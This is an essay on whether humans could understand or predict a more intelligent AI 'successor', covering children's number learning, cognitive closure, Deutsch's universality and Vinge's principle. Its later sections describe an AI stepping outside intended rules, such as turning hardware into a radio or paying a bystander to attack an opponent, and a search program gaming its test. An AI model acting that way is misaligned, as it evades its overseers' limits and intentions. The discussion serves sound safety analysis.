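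Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Carey studied this change in *Never Getting to Zero* (2005). They interviewed third to sixth graders, roughly eight to twelve years old, about numbers and physical quantities. They asked, for example, whether there are numbers between 0 and 1, and whether someone who kept dividing a number in half would ever get to zero. Children who mentioned numbers between 0 and 1 without prompting were much more likely to say that the halving would never reach zero. Those who said this were also better at judging which of two fractions or decimals was larger, and more likely to read a fraction as one number divided by another.

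The answers about number also went with the answers about matter. Children who thought that one could go on dividing a number forever tended to think the same of physical quantities. Many of the others believed that a small enough piece of something weighs nothing at all. (Atoms do not affect this point, since cutting does not make matter vanish even if the cutting has to stop somewhere.)

Because these were interviews, they cannot show whether ideas about number change ideas about matter or the other way round, and children who are generally good at school may do well on everything. The education research organisation TERC found that almost half of third-graders who had not had its lessons thought some clay would always be left after repeated cutting, but few saw that the same is true of numbers. Some of those few talked about "cutting" numbers, which suggests that many children may understand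 this about clay first and use it to think about number.

Carey describes lessons by Smith that teach children to distinguish weight from density. Many children begin with a single idea of heaviness that covers both, so they cannot explain why a large log floats and a small pebble sinks. The teacher gives them the formula "density equals weight divided by volume", from which they at first learn only that one thing equals a second divided by a third. The children then work with drawings of boxes that contain dots, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots in each box for density. The teacher also points out that fifty grains of rice weigh something, so one grain must weigh something too. Gradually, "weight" and "density" come to mean different things to the children.

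The children cannot learn *density* first and *weight* afterwards, because each gets its meaning partly from its contrast with the other. If a successor's concepts came in groups like this, an explanation of any one might sound empty or false to us until we had most of the others.

### Counting that starts again after nine

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* that Carey's process cannot produce the concept of the natural numbers, the endless series 1, 2, 3 and so on. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both guess, as Carey describes, that the next word stands for one more object.

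Fran then learns ordinary English counting. A "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a system in which "none" comes after "nine" and the list starts again. Jan says there are "none" when she sees ten cookies and "one" when she sees eleven or twenty-one. She follows the rule as faithfully as Fran, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock.

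Rips and colleagues think the twins' problem differs from the risk that all learning from examples carries because any set of examples fits many rules. When the twins make the guess, neither has a word for anything after "nine", so "the next word" has no meaning there, and they have no rival rules to choose between.

Three further conditions would rule out Jan's system and others like it. The list must have a first word that does not come after any other, which excludes circles. Two different words must never have the same next word, which excludes a list that goes up to "nine" and then back to "five", since "five" would follow both "four" and "nine". And every word on the list must be reachable from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. But these are the axioms with which the mathematician Richard Dedekind defined the natural numbers in 1888. In a more specific version of Fodor's argument,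 Rips and colleagues conclude that children who knew all this would already have the concept and would not need bootstrapping.

Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, argued that a later version of this criticism relied on a mistaken idea of what counts as a precursor of a concept. She also claimed little for the first step. In 2011 she doubted that a three-year-old who has just understood counting has any mental symbol for the *successor* relation, the relation between each number and the next, and she expected many more episodes of bootstrapping before the child has the full concept. At first, children's understanding covers only the number words they can recite.

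That seems to me a good reply. Jan's strange counting does not show that she failed to learn what "seven" means at three, when her list still ended at nine, and learning even that much would be enough to refute Fodor. But the reply concedes that nobody has yet explained how children get from a finite list to the idea that numbers go on forever.

Later experiments support the modest version of Carey's account. Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and David Barner, in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2017), tested 100 children aged four to seven. They found that children were about five and a half or six before they could name the successor of every number in their count list and knew that every number has one. Children learn to count out objects correctly roughly two years earlier. A four-year-old may count twelve buttons without a mistake but not know whether one more would make thirteen or fourteen.

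Even then, children may accept one part of the idea of infinity without accepting another that seems to follow from it. In *Everything is Infinite*, Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 112 American children aged four to seven. Most believed in some kind of infinity, but more agreed that one can always add another number than that numbers are endless. According to *Symbolic representations of infinity*, many adults, including some primary school teachers, never get beyond a rudimentary understanding of infinity.

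Grasping a concept is a matter of degree. People can use its symbols well long before they see what follows from them. With a successor's help, people might similarly learn to use the successor's symbols and get correct answers while missing implications that are obvious to the successor.

### Learning without a teacher

The children in these studies learned the list of number words from adults who already had the concept and who corrected their mistakes. Fran ends up with the right numbers and Jan with the wrong ones because their teachers chose to say different things after "nine".

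Somebody must once have learned without such a teacher. Carey thinks exact numbers probably began with tallies, such as notches on a stick, where each mark stands for one object. People may have used their fingers before that. A shepherd with a notched stick can tell whether a sheep is missing without a word for how many there are. But Carey admits that this doesn't explain how anyone first thought of using a finger or a notch this way.

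In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun makes the planets move, and he coined the term *vis motrix*, "moving force", for whatever the sun gives off that does this. He then spent years filling in its properties by comparing it with light and magnetism. Carey counts it as an ancestor of Newton's gravity, though in Newton's theory the planets need nothing to keep them moving, and gravity explains why they curve instead of going straight. James Clerk Maxwell likewise began his theory of electromagnetism with the mathematics of forces in a fluid, before anyone had the concepts he ended up with.

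People sometimes use a notation for centuries before anyone can say clearly what it stands for. *What is the point of a base system* traces how mathematicians extended decimal notation from whole numbers to fractions and then to numbers like pi. They argued for a long time about whether all of these were really numbers. Simon Stevin did not give the first clear account of how they belong together until the sixteenth century, after al-Kashi had written pi in decimals.

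So a teacher is not strictly necessary. Kepler could coin a term by description, as "whatever the sun gives off that moves the planets", and use it to guide his work before he had a clear concept of it. But he had careful records of the planets' positions, and Maxwell had Michael Faraday's experiments. Both could describe these observations in terms they already understood and reject ideas that did not fit. Someone today can coin a phrase such as "whatever a successor has in place of fairness", but has nothing comparable to test it against. Even good observations do not guarantee success. Chemists used "phlogiston" in much the same way as Kepler used *vis motrix*, and nobody could have told from the words alone which would lead to a successful theory.

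Once a successor existed, people could study its behaviour, and it might be willing to teach them. A chess program has already taught some grandmasters. Whether the lessons worked would also depend on the pupils. At Kyoto University, Tetsuro Matsuzawa taught a chimpanzee named Ai to match numerals to groups of up to nine objects. She had patient teachers and the right symbols, but she needed roughly as much training for each new numeral as for the one before, and she never worked out the general rule, as most children do at three or four.

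## Cognitive closure and universal understanding

Ai the chimpanzee may never work out how the numerals continue, however patient her teachers are. Some philosophers think that the make-up of the human mind likewise prevents people from reaching some truths, a condition they call *cognitive closure*. If a successor's thoughts included truths that people are closed to, the middle version of the claim would be true of those thoughts, and no amount of study would help people grasp them.

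The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, distinguishes *problems*, which human minds could in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they could not. What counts as a mystery depends on the kind of creature. Rats never learn to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because they lack the concept of a prime number, but ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot.

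Chomsky thinks that limits like these follow from ordinary biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives the mind some abilities rules out others. He calls this a truism, and it makes it likely that human minds have some limits. It is less clear that any of these limits keeps people from a truth, because he also mentions that people can sometimes match the ants by using instruments. A sailor without the ant's abilities can still find her way home with a compass and a chart.

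### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), argues that one particular truth is beyond us. He calls a type of mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A mind can recognise a problem and still be closed to the solution. His example is a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume mistakenly thought human minds do. Such a mind could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never think of molecules.

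McGinn thinks that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, calls this property P, and considers how anyone might form a concept of P:

1. Introspection shows people their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
2. Perception shows only things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why there is any experience.
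3. Inference can reach things that nobody perceives. People formed the concept of a molecule, for example, by imagining very small objects. But people introduce such things to explain what they have observed, and McGinn argues that physical observations of the brain never call for anything except more physical properties.

He concludes that we will never understand P, although P may be quite simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language, yet people understand language better. He thinks the obstacle is the type of problem, not its size, so larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts of the brain and the mind from perception and introspection. If he is right, a mind that understood P would differ from ours in kind. He can just about imagine such a mind, which would think about brains as abstractly as we think about numbers.

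The step about inference is the easiest to doubt. Researchers try to explain more than what they see in the brain. They also ask people what they are feeling during a scan, and they want to know why the reports and the scans go together. This evidence already includes consciousness, so the best explanation might require a property that links consciousness to the brain. McGinn could answer that people would still have to build the concept of this property out of the wrong materials. However, physicists have introduced concepts, such as curved space-time, that are not small versions of anything they had seen.

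McGinn later proposed a more general reason for the difficulty, which Vlerick (2014) describes in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. McGinn argued that people understand a subject by finding its basic parts and the laws by which these combine, as they do with words in grammar or lines in geometry, and that consciousness does not seem to be made of parts in this way. Vlerick objects that some sciences, such as epidemiology and climate science, rely heavily on statistics and do not appear to fit this pattern. This objection counts against McGinn's general account of human thought, but consciousness might still be beyond human understanding for some other reason.

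### A million limited species

Wolpert argues that human cognition has limits, but he does not say where they lie. No other species that has lived on Earth could understand all of human science, so all of them have had cognitive limits. Humans are the only species for which this is unknown. He suggests treating the other species as data and applying a rule like Laplace's law of succession to estimate how likely humans are to have limits too.

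Under the rule, if something has happened in *s* of *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that, before the first trial, every possible underlying rate was equally likely. Wolpert speaks of billions of species, but this example uses a million. If all million are limited, the probability that the next is limited is 1,000,001/1,000,002. Humans would then have slightly less than one chance in a million of being free of limits.

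This figure is much too extreme. Related species inherited much of their brains from common ancestors, so the million species are not independent trials. If there were only ten independent cases, the rule would give 11/12, which leaves humans one chance in twelve.

We also already know that humans are very unusual in the ability that matters here, so we can't treat them as just the next species in the series. Suppose someone had asked whether the next species would be unable to do science at all. A million species out of a million are unable to, so the rule again gives a probability of 1,000,001/1,000,002, but humans do science. We therefore learn little about how far this ability extends in humans by counting the species that lack it.

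Measuring the other species by human science makes this worse. A species that fails to understand some of it counts as limited, but one that understood all of it would count as unknown, as humans do, so no species could ever count as unlimited. The most useful comparison would be with other species that understand human science, but there are none. With no trials, *s* and *n* are both zero, and the rule gives a probability of one half, which is just its starting assumption.

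The test is fair to other animals, since a rat that cannot understand prime numbers is missing something. Wolpert considers whether another species might have a science that people fail to recognise. He first answers that such a species would have transformed the planet to suit itself, as humans have. He then admits that whales might know a great deal but have no hands with which to apply that knowledge.

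His argument from evolution is better. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should give a species little more intelligence than is useful for its way of life. If fully understanding reality requires some ability that was no use on the African savanna, we probably lack it. But by the same reasoning, humans should not have been able to discover quantum mechanics. Wolpert explains that people's tools and culture have built on each other and greatly enlarged their original abilities. He doubts that this has given them any new kind of ability, but his opponents think it has.

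### Symbols and questions

Wolpert doubts that the finite strings of symbols used in both mathematics and language can express everything about reality, partly because he thinks people developed language for purposes such as boasting around the fire after a hunt. It would be extraordinarily lucky if a tool made for such purposes could also describe all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might also believe it had exactly the right tool.

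Wolpert takes a similar view of category theory, which describes almost every branch of mathematics in terms of objects and the arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this simplicity beautiful. He suggests that it may come from the simple minds of the people who created the mathematics.

Language and mathematics may also share a form because people can copy strings of symbols exactly. A smudged letter can be only one of a limited set, and a scribe can usually tell which from the rest of the word, whereas a smudge on a drawing of a coastline destroys detail for good. Genes are also strings of symbols, written in four chemical letters, and they existed billions of years before anyone spoke. Such strings may be useful to any creature that has to store and pass on complicated information. This makes them look less like a human peculiarity, although it does not show that they can express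 everything.

Wolpert's most radical example is the paramecium, a single-celled creature that responds to chemicals in the water. It cannot understand physicists' questions or answers, or even the idea of a question. Wolpert wonders whether people lack something equally basic. This would be very different from the limit McGinn describes, since people can at least see that consciousness is puzzling. If we lacked something as basic as the idea of a question, we might not notice the gap, just as a paramecium is not puzzled by anything.

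So our not noticing a gap in our understanding is weak evidence that there is none. The comparison with a paramecium is also weak evidence for a gap, because a paramecium has no concepts and a person has some, and evolution having made that leap once does not mean there is another like it above us. Wolpert suggests that a missing ability might show up indirectly, in events that physicists call random or in constants of nature that they can measure but not explain. A better mind might make sense of these, but the events might also just be random and the constants might have no explanation.

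### Stating an answer and grasping it

People might be able to write down a true theory that never makes sense to any of them. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, therefore distinguish two kinds of closure. A mind is *representationally* closed to something if it can never produce a true theory of it. It is *psychologically* closed to a theory if it can never get an intuitive grasp of the theory, even with a copy in front of it. This leaves four possible situations:

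| Can people state the true theory? | Can they grasp it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | How DNA carries inherited traits |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |
| No | No | How the brain produces consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No, but they grasp a false theory instead | The theory that the mind is a separate, non-physical substance, if McGinn is right |

In quantum superposition, a particle can be in two locations at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe how such particles behave. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that people can fail to grasp an answer intuitively and still be able to represent it. An intuitive grasp also does not show that a theory is true, since Ptolemy's astronomy is easy enough to grasp but wrong.

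Chomsky's account of Newton fits this distinction. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood a phenomenon only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that pushed on one another. In Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd, but physicists kept the theory. According to Chomsky, they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He sees this as a sign that human understanding has limits, whereas Vlerick and Boudry's argument suggests that it was a success. They may agree about the history and disagree only about what counts as understanding.

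The quantum example, however, is mostly about a feeling. A physicist who finds superposition bizarre can still reason with it and explain to a student why an argument about it fails. If grasping a thought means being able to think it and use it in inference, she grasps it. A theory that nobody could reason with would be much worse. It would be like the explanation of a long checkmate to a child who knows every word in it but can't follow it. Vlerick and Boudry would be right that people had such a theory, but it would be far less useful to them than quantum theory is.

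Vlerick and Boudry are also a little unfair to McGinn when they say his arguments concern only psychological closure. His 1989 paper starts from people's bewilderment about consciousness, but its main argument is about how people form concepts, and if that argument worked, nobody could state the true theory either. In a footnote, Vlerick and Boudry say they have not shown that human minds are free of closure. They claim only that McGinn has not proved his case.

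### Writing, instruments and other people

Jerry Fodor also argued for closure. He reasoned that any mind has some built-in structure that limits which thoughts it can have, so some truths are beyond it. Vlerick accepts that a mind's thoughts are limited but denies that this must put some truths beyond it, because different thoughts can represent the same thing.

He imagines two creatures that locate points in different ways. On a square map, the first might say a village is 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way up. The second divides the map into quarters and says the village is in the upper left one, then in the lower right quarter of that, then in the lower left quarter of that, and so on. It may be unable to understand coordinates, but it can locate the village as precisely as the first can.

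This shows that a limit on thoughts does not have to be a limit on truths, though it sometimes is. For example, a person confined to the first-order language of addition, multiplication and "less than" can approximate pi as closely as they like but never define it. Vlerick argues only that closure does not follow from the mere fact that minds have a structure, and does not deny that such limits exist.

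His other reply is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn all consider the mind without its aids, which is like judging how much a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. A ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that no adult could solve in their head, and litmus paper lets a chemist detect acids that she has no sense organ for. Other people are aids too. A colour-blind man can find out which objects are red by relying on his wife, and Einstein built on the work of generations of earlier scientists.

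McGinn could say that more power of this sort will not help people who lack the right kind of concept. Vlerick answers that aids also change how people reason. Kant thought the human mind could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute, but Einstein replaced this picture with the help of mathematics and instruments. To prove that people are closed to a truth, someone would have to show that no possible aid, including those nobody has thought of yet, could make up for the missing concept.

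Even a true claim of closure probably could not meet this standard. Aids also help only minds that can use them, so giving a rat a pencil would not help it understand prime numbers.

As aids do more of the work, it also becomes less clear who understands the result. Suppose 400 engineers design an aircraft, and each understands one part of it. Together they can state everything that matters about the aircraft, though none of them understands the whole. If computers replace 399 of them, the remaining engineer and her computers can still state everything, but she understands no more than before. If a successor replaced the computers, "people and their aids" could state any theory the successor could write down. Representational closure would then be very easy to escape, but escaping it would not be worth much.

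### Deutsch's reply to Rees

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure altogether. He defends *universality*, the thesis that human minds, given time and aids, can understand anything that can be understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's reply has two steps:

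1. If our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up for this with aids. People have done so for centuries with pencil and paper, and they now have computers.
2. If the limit is qualitative, so that no aid could remove it, then part of the world is inexplicable to us. Deutsch thinks that to believe this is to bring back the supernatural.

In a 2021 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, he explained the second step by saying that everything beyond such a barrier would be just as it would be if Zeus ruled there. It would still affect us, although we could never understand it.

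Cowen objected that he would never understand how the prime numbers are distributed, even if mathematicians settled all the conjectures about them. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything. He means only that our understanding can always improve, so his thesis is more modest than it first sounds.

The comparison with Zeus does not seem right, because the laws of nature do not govern a supernatural being, whereas McGinn's property P is an ordinary natural property. If it were hidden from us, that would be because of our own limits. Prime numbers do not become supernatural because rats cannot understand them. Deutsch does have a fair complaint about method, since people could say "this is beyond us" about anything, and saying it might stop them from looking for an explanation. That is a reason to keep looking, but it does not guarantee that there is an explanation people can find.

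Deutsch would not accept the comparison with rats, because he thinks humans explain things and other animals probably do not. He told Cowen about the animal behaviour researcher Richard Byrne, who watched wild gorillas use a complicated series of hand movements to get at food. Some had injured thumbs, which made one movement useless, but they still made it every time. Deutsch concludes that the gorillas had copied the movements without knowing what each was for. A person who does something pointless can usually give a reason for it, even if the reason is a bad one.

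If Deutsch is right about gorillas, then humans can do something that gorillas cannot, but it doesn't follow that anyone who can explain some things can explain everything. Chomsky replies to Deutsch that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. Similarly, our explanations might keep improving forever and still leave something out.

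Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Rees's view is the more scientific one because natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. It adds that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch believes it does make sense if one accepts that there are many universes, but he told Cowen that most physicists do not accept this. The disagreement makes quantum mechanics a poor example of universal understanding, though it does not show that the theory is beyond human understanding.

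### A child who runs a program

The case for universal understanding often begins with computers. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing described a kind of simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following fixed rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can compute anything that any other can, given the right instructions on the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any calculation that has a definite step-by-step method.

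With pencil, paper and enough time, a person can run any program that a general-purpose computer can by following the same rules by hand. The Deep Dish's *Book review* gives this as the start of Deutsch's reasoning. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* goes further and says that people's ability to explain things "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis".

People can run a program without understanding it, which is a problem for this inference. For example, a six-year-old girl might have a strip of paper with 1 0 1 1 written on it and a card with two rules. She starts at the right-hand end. If she sees a 1, she changes it to 0 and moves one place left. If she sees a 0, she changes it to 1 and stops. She changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, which leaves 1 1 0 0.

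A child can follow rules for flipping symbols and, without knowing it, add one to eleven in binary notation and get twelve. She may think she is playing a game. With a much longer list of rules and a great deal of patience, she could calculate a comet's orbit the same way without learning anything about comets.

Deutsch told Cowen that he thinks he is nothing more than a program running in his brain. A defender of Deutsch could reasonably reply that if understanding means running the right program, and a person can run any program, then a person can run the one that understands. But even if this is true, the understanding would belong to the whole system of rules, paper and child, not to the child. If asked what she did, she would still say that she flipped symbols. Likewise, a person who ran a successor's program by hand would carry out the steps that produce its thoughts without having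 those thoughts herself.

Understanding a calculation usually takes more than carrying it out. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time gives 500,500, but someone who notices that they form 500 pairs, each adding up to 1,001, gets the same answer, sees why it is right, and can use the trick on other sums. The Church–Turing thesis is about getting answers, not about seeing why they are right.

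Deutsch is more cautious than some of his admirers. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he treats computing and explaining as different kinds of universality. He guesses that any true artificial intelligence would be a general-purpose explainer, and he only tentatively assumes that there are no intermediate levels. That is reasonable, but Turing's results are about computing, so they don't make an assumption about explaining equally certain.

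### Memory, time and invention

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but brains, notebooks and computers are all finite, and every real computer is too small for some programs. Deutsch can reply that people can always add more paper, which deals with many cases. But a person must still take in what is on the paper, and Wolpert notes that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. If an argument makes sense only to someone who sees how forty things fit together, a person may write down all forty and still never see the connection.

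Time causes similar problems. A person doing one step a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ years to run a program of 10²⁴ steps, more than two million times the age of the universe. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in about twelve days. So Deutsch is right that aids can supply the speed, but the person then gets only the result, without following the steps. To understand it, she needs a much shorter explanation, and one may not exist.

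There may also be limits that no amount of speed or memory would remove. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But mathematicians can describe a machine with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that supplies these answers, and Wolpert points out that such a machine would solve problems that no ordinary machine could solve in any amount of time. A successor with an oracle would differ from us in kind. Nobody knows how to build one, and the laws of physics may not allow it, so this possibility is more a reason to doubt that universality is certain than a reason to expect such a successor.

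Following an explanation is also much easier than inventing one. Most students can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies together all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the list must have missed a prime. Very few of these students would have found the proof by themselves. Deutsch's thesis is about creating explanations. Even if people could follow every explanation they were given, there might be some that no human would ever come up with.

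People would need both abilities until a successor existed. After that, they might need only the easier one, because the successor could do the inventing.

### In principle and in practice

Everybody agrees that human understanding has practical limits. People die, forget things and get tired, and many never follow relativity even with a good teacher. Suppose a successor has a theory whose shortest explanation in human terms would take three hundred years to read. Nobody will understand it, and for someone who has to deal with the successor next week, it hardly matters whether the obstacle is the length or a missing concept. The difference matters more over a century, because longer lives or a cleverer explanation might overcome the length but would not supply the concept.

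The dispute about what is possible in principle is harder to settle, partly because "in principle" can mean either "with unlimited time and paper" or "with any aids that people could actually build". A theory too long to store in the universe would be within human reach in the first sense but not in the second. "People" is ambiguous too, since a large group might be able to state and use a theory that no individual could understand.

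Even with these meanings separated, it remains open whether there is any truth that people could not state no matter what aid they had. McGinn's property P is still the most specific candidate. It is also open whether people, given enough time, would come to grasp everything they can state. The success of science so far is some evidence for Deutsch's view, but it covers only questions that people were able to ask, so it cannot rule out that there are others, as Wolpert suspects.

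Even if Deutsch is right in principle, his view is of limited help to people who want to understand a successor before it arrives. They could eventually invent the right concepts, but there is no reason to expect them to do so in time.

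## Predicting a thinker one does not understand

People may be able to predict a successor without having its concepts, just as a butterfly can avoid people without understanding them. But an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper seems to rule out such prediction, because a successor would act on knowledge that nobody has yet.

### Popper on future knowledge

Popper published the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. It has three main steps:

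1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step convincing in itself. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1900 had predicted the whole content of general relativity, with good reasons to believe it, she would already have had the theory, and Einstein would not have discovered it later.

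Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery, with the grounds for it, before anyone makes it, but not predicting that somebody will make a discovery or what will follow from it. A doctor can expect that researchers will find a vaccine for a disease, and that fewer children will then die, without knowing what the vaccine will contain. Popper said that he had refuted only the possibility of predicting developments that the growth of knowledge might influence, and that economists could still predict what will happen under given conditions.

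Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge nobody has now, then nobody has it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have a strictly logical refutation. It matters less here, because anyone who supposes there will be a successor already supposes it will know things we do not.

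Popper also had a more practical reason for doubting long-range forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human society is neither. A world with a successor in it would probably repeat itself even less. There would be very little basis for predicting what cities would look like a century after its arrival, but it might be much easier to predict who would win a game against it.

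### Deep Blue and the rating formula

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its chess moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents also cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. They may still be able to predict who will win. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will bring about.

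The rating system that chess federations use puts numbers on this confidence. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Rating lead (D) | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

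Under the Elo formula used in chess, a player rated 400 points below his opponent should expect to score about nine points from a hundred games, and one rated 800 points below should expect about one. The formula uses only the players' ratings, with no information about their moves. Suppose the weaker player can guess each of his opponent's moves correctly half the time. His chance of guessing all forty moves of a game is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion, although he can be nearly certain that he will lose. Against an even stronger opponent, he can be more certain of losing, but he will probably be worse at guessing the moves.

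The unpredictability of Deep Blue's moves does not by itself justify confidence that it will win. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer is equally unsure of the next move in both cases, but should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has some strength the observer missed, while a strange move by the random program is probably a blunder.

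The formula also shows when people should not be confident. Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997. The formula gives a score of 3½ out of 6 for a lead of about 58 points, so even someone who knew both players' strength exactly could not have been sure who would win. The programmers could be much surer that Deep Blue would *try* to win. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew this from how it searched possible continuations of the game.

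Vinge's Principle applies to predictors with limited time. As a reader of Arbital objected, someone could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

### What the prediction depends on

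Someone who predicts that Deep Blue will beat an amateur relies on three pieces of knowledge:

1. what the agent is trying to bring about;
2. the rules of the domain, including what counts as success;
3. evidence that the agent is skilled enough to overcome whatever stands in its way.

Evidence of a thinker's skill can make a prediction worse if the thinker's goal is unknown. Suppose a strong chess player wants her young son to win a game without noticing that she is helping him. A spectator who knows her rating but not her intention will predict that she wins. A higher rating would make the spectator more confident in this wrong prediction, while greater skill would help her lose without her son noticing.

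People may be able to predict some of what a thinker will do without knowing its goal, because many goals require the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought its makers would influence its values, so people could narrow down what it would do by asking what the makers were likely to want.

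The argument about means is the stronger of the two, since more energy and materials would help with most large projects, but it assumes that the successor has a large project. The argument about makers assumes that makers can give a successor the values they intend, and people have often built things that did not work as intended.

Evidence of skill is also hard to get before a successor exists. Chess players earn their ratings in games, and a successor will not have played any. People could use its design as evidence, as Deep Blue's programmers did, but only if they understood the design. Skill matters less in some domains than in others. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy, so no successor could do better within the rules.

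### Options that nobody has listed

A successor might not stay within the rules that people have in mind. Arbital's tic-tac-toe player could turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the options it might use. It is *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts people do not know to form plans they would not recognise as good even if they saw them beforehand.

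Arbital illustrates the strong form with an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. The household might understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they do not know the physics that makes it work.

An agent does not have to be intelligent to surprise people in this way. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which a program searched for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The output oscillated, but the circuit was not an oscillator. Someone who predicted that the program would succeed would have been right by the researchers' test but wrong about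 whether they would get what they wanted.

If the eleventh-century household knew that the builder of the air conditioner wanted to cool the house and had cooled many others, they could predict that theirs would be cool too, but not that the machine would be noisy or need a power station. In chess this hardly matters, because players care mainly about the result, which is also the program's goal. With a successor, people would care about many things besides its goal. Knowing the goal tells them little about those, so Vingean uncertainty gives less reassurance about a successor than about a chess program.

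How uncontainable a successor would be depends on the domain. Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for expecting it to be highly uncontainable. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and people have already found surprising ways to exploit them. The second, a historical argument, is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. The historical argument is better evidence than comparisons with dogs or flatworms, but it supports only uncertainty about a successor's options.

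The inference may fail in a different way for a being that has nothing much like beliefs or goals. People could still observe that the river-keeper, which controls sluices without thinking in sentences, has kept the towns dry in every storm so far, and expect it to do so again. This is ordinary induction, which becomes unreliable when conditions change. If the river-keeper had the goal of protecting towns, people could expect it to protect a newly built one too, but its record in the old towns does not by itself support that expectation.

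### Approving a successor

An agent that builds its own successor faces the same problem as people who wait for one. It has to approve the design without knowing what the new agent will do in each situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a problem of delegating to a much more intelligent agent. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized it in 2013 as the *tiling agents* problem.

Suppose a program controls the signals on a railway and gives an order only if it can prove that the order is safe. It may hand over control to a new program that plans further ahead. It cannot list the new program's orders and check them one at a time, so it needs a proof that any order the new program gives will be safe. That proof would follow from two premises, that the new program gives only orders it has proved safe and that whatever it proves is true.

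Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, gets in the way. Let T be a formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose rules a machine can follow. For any sentence P:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

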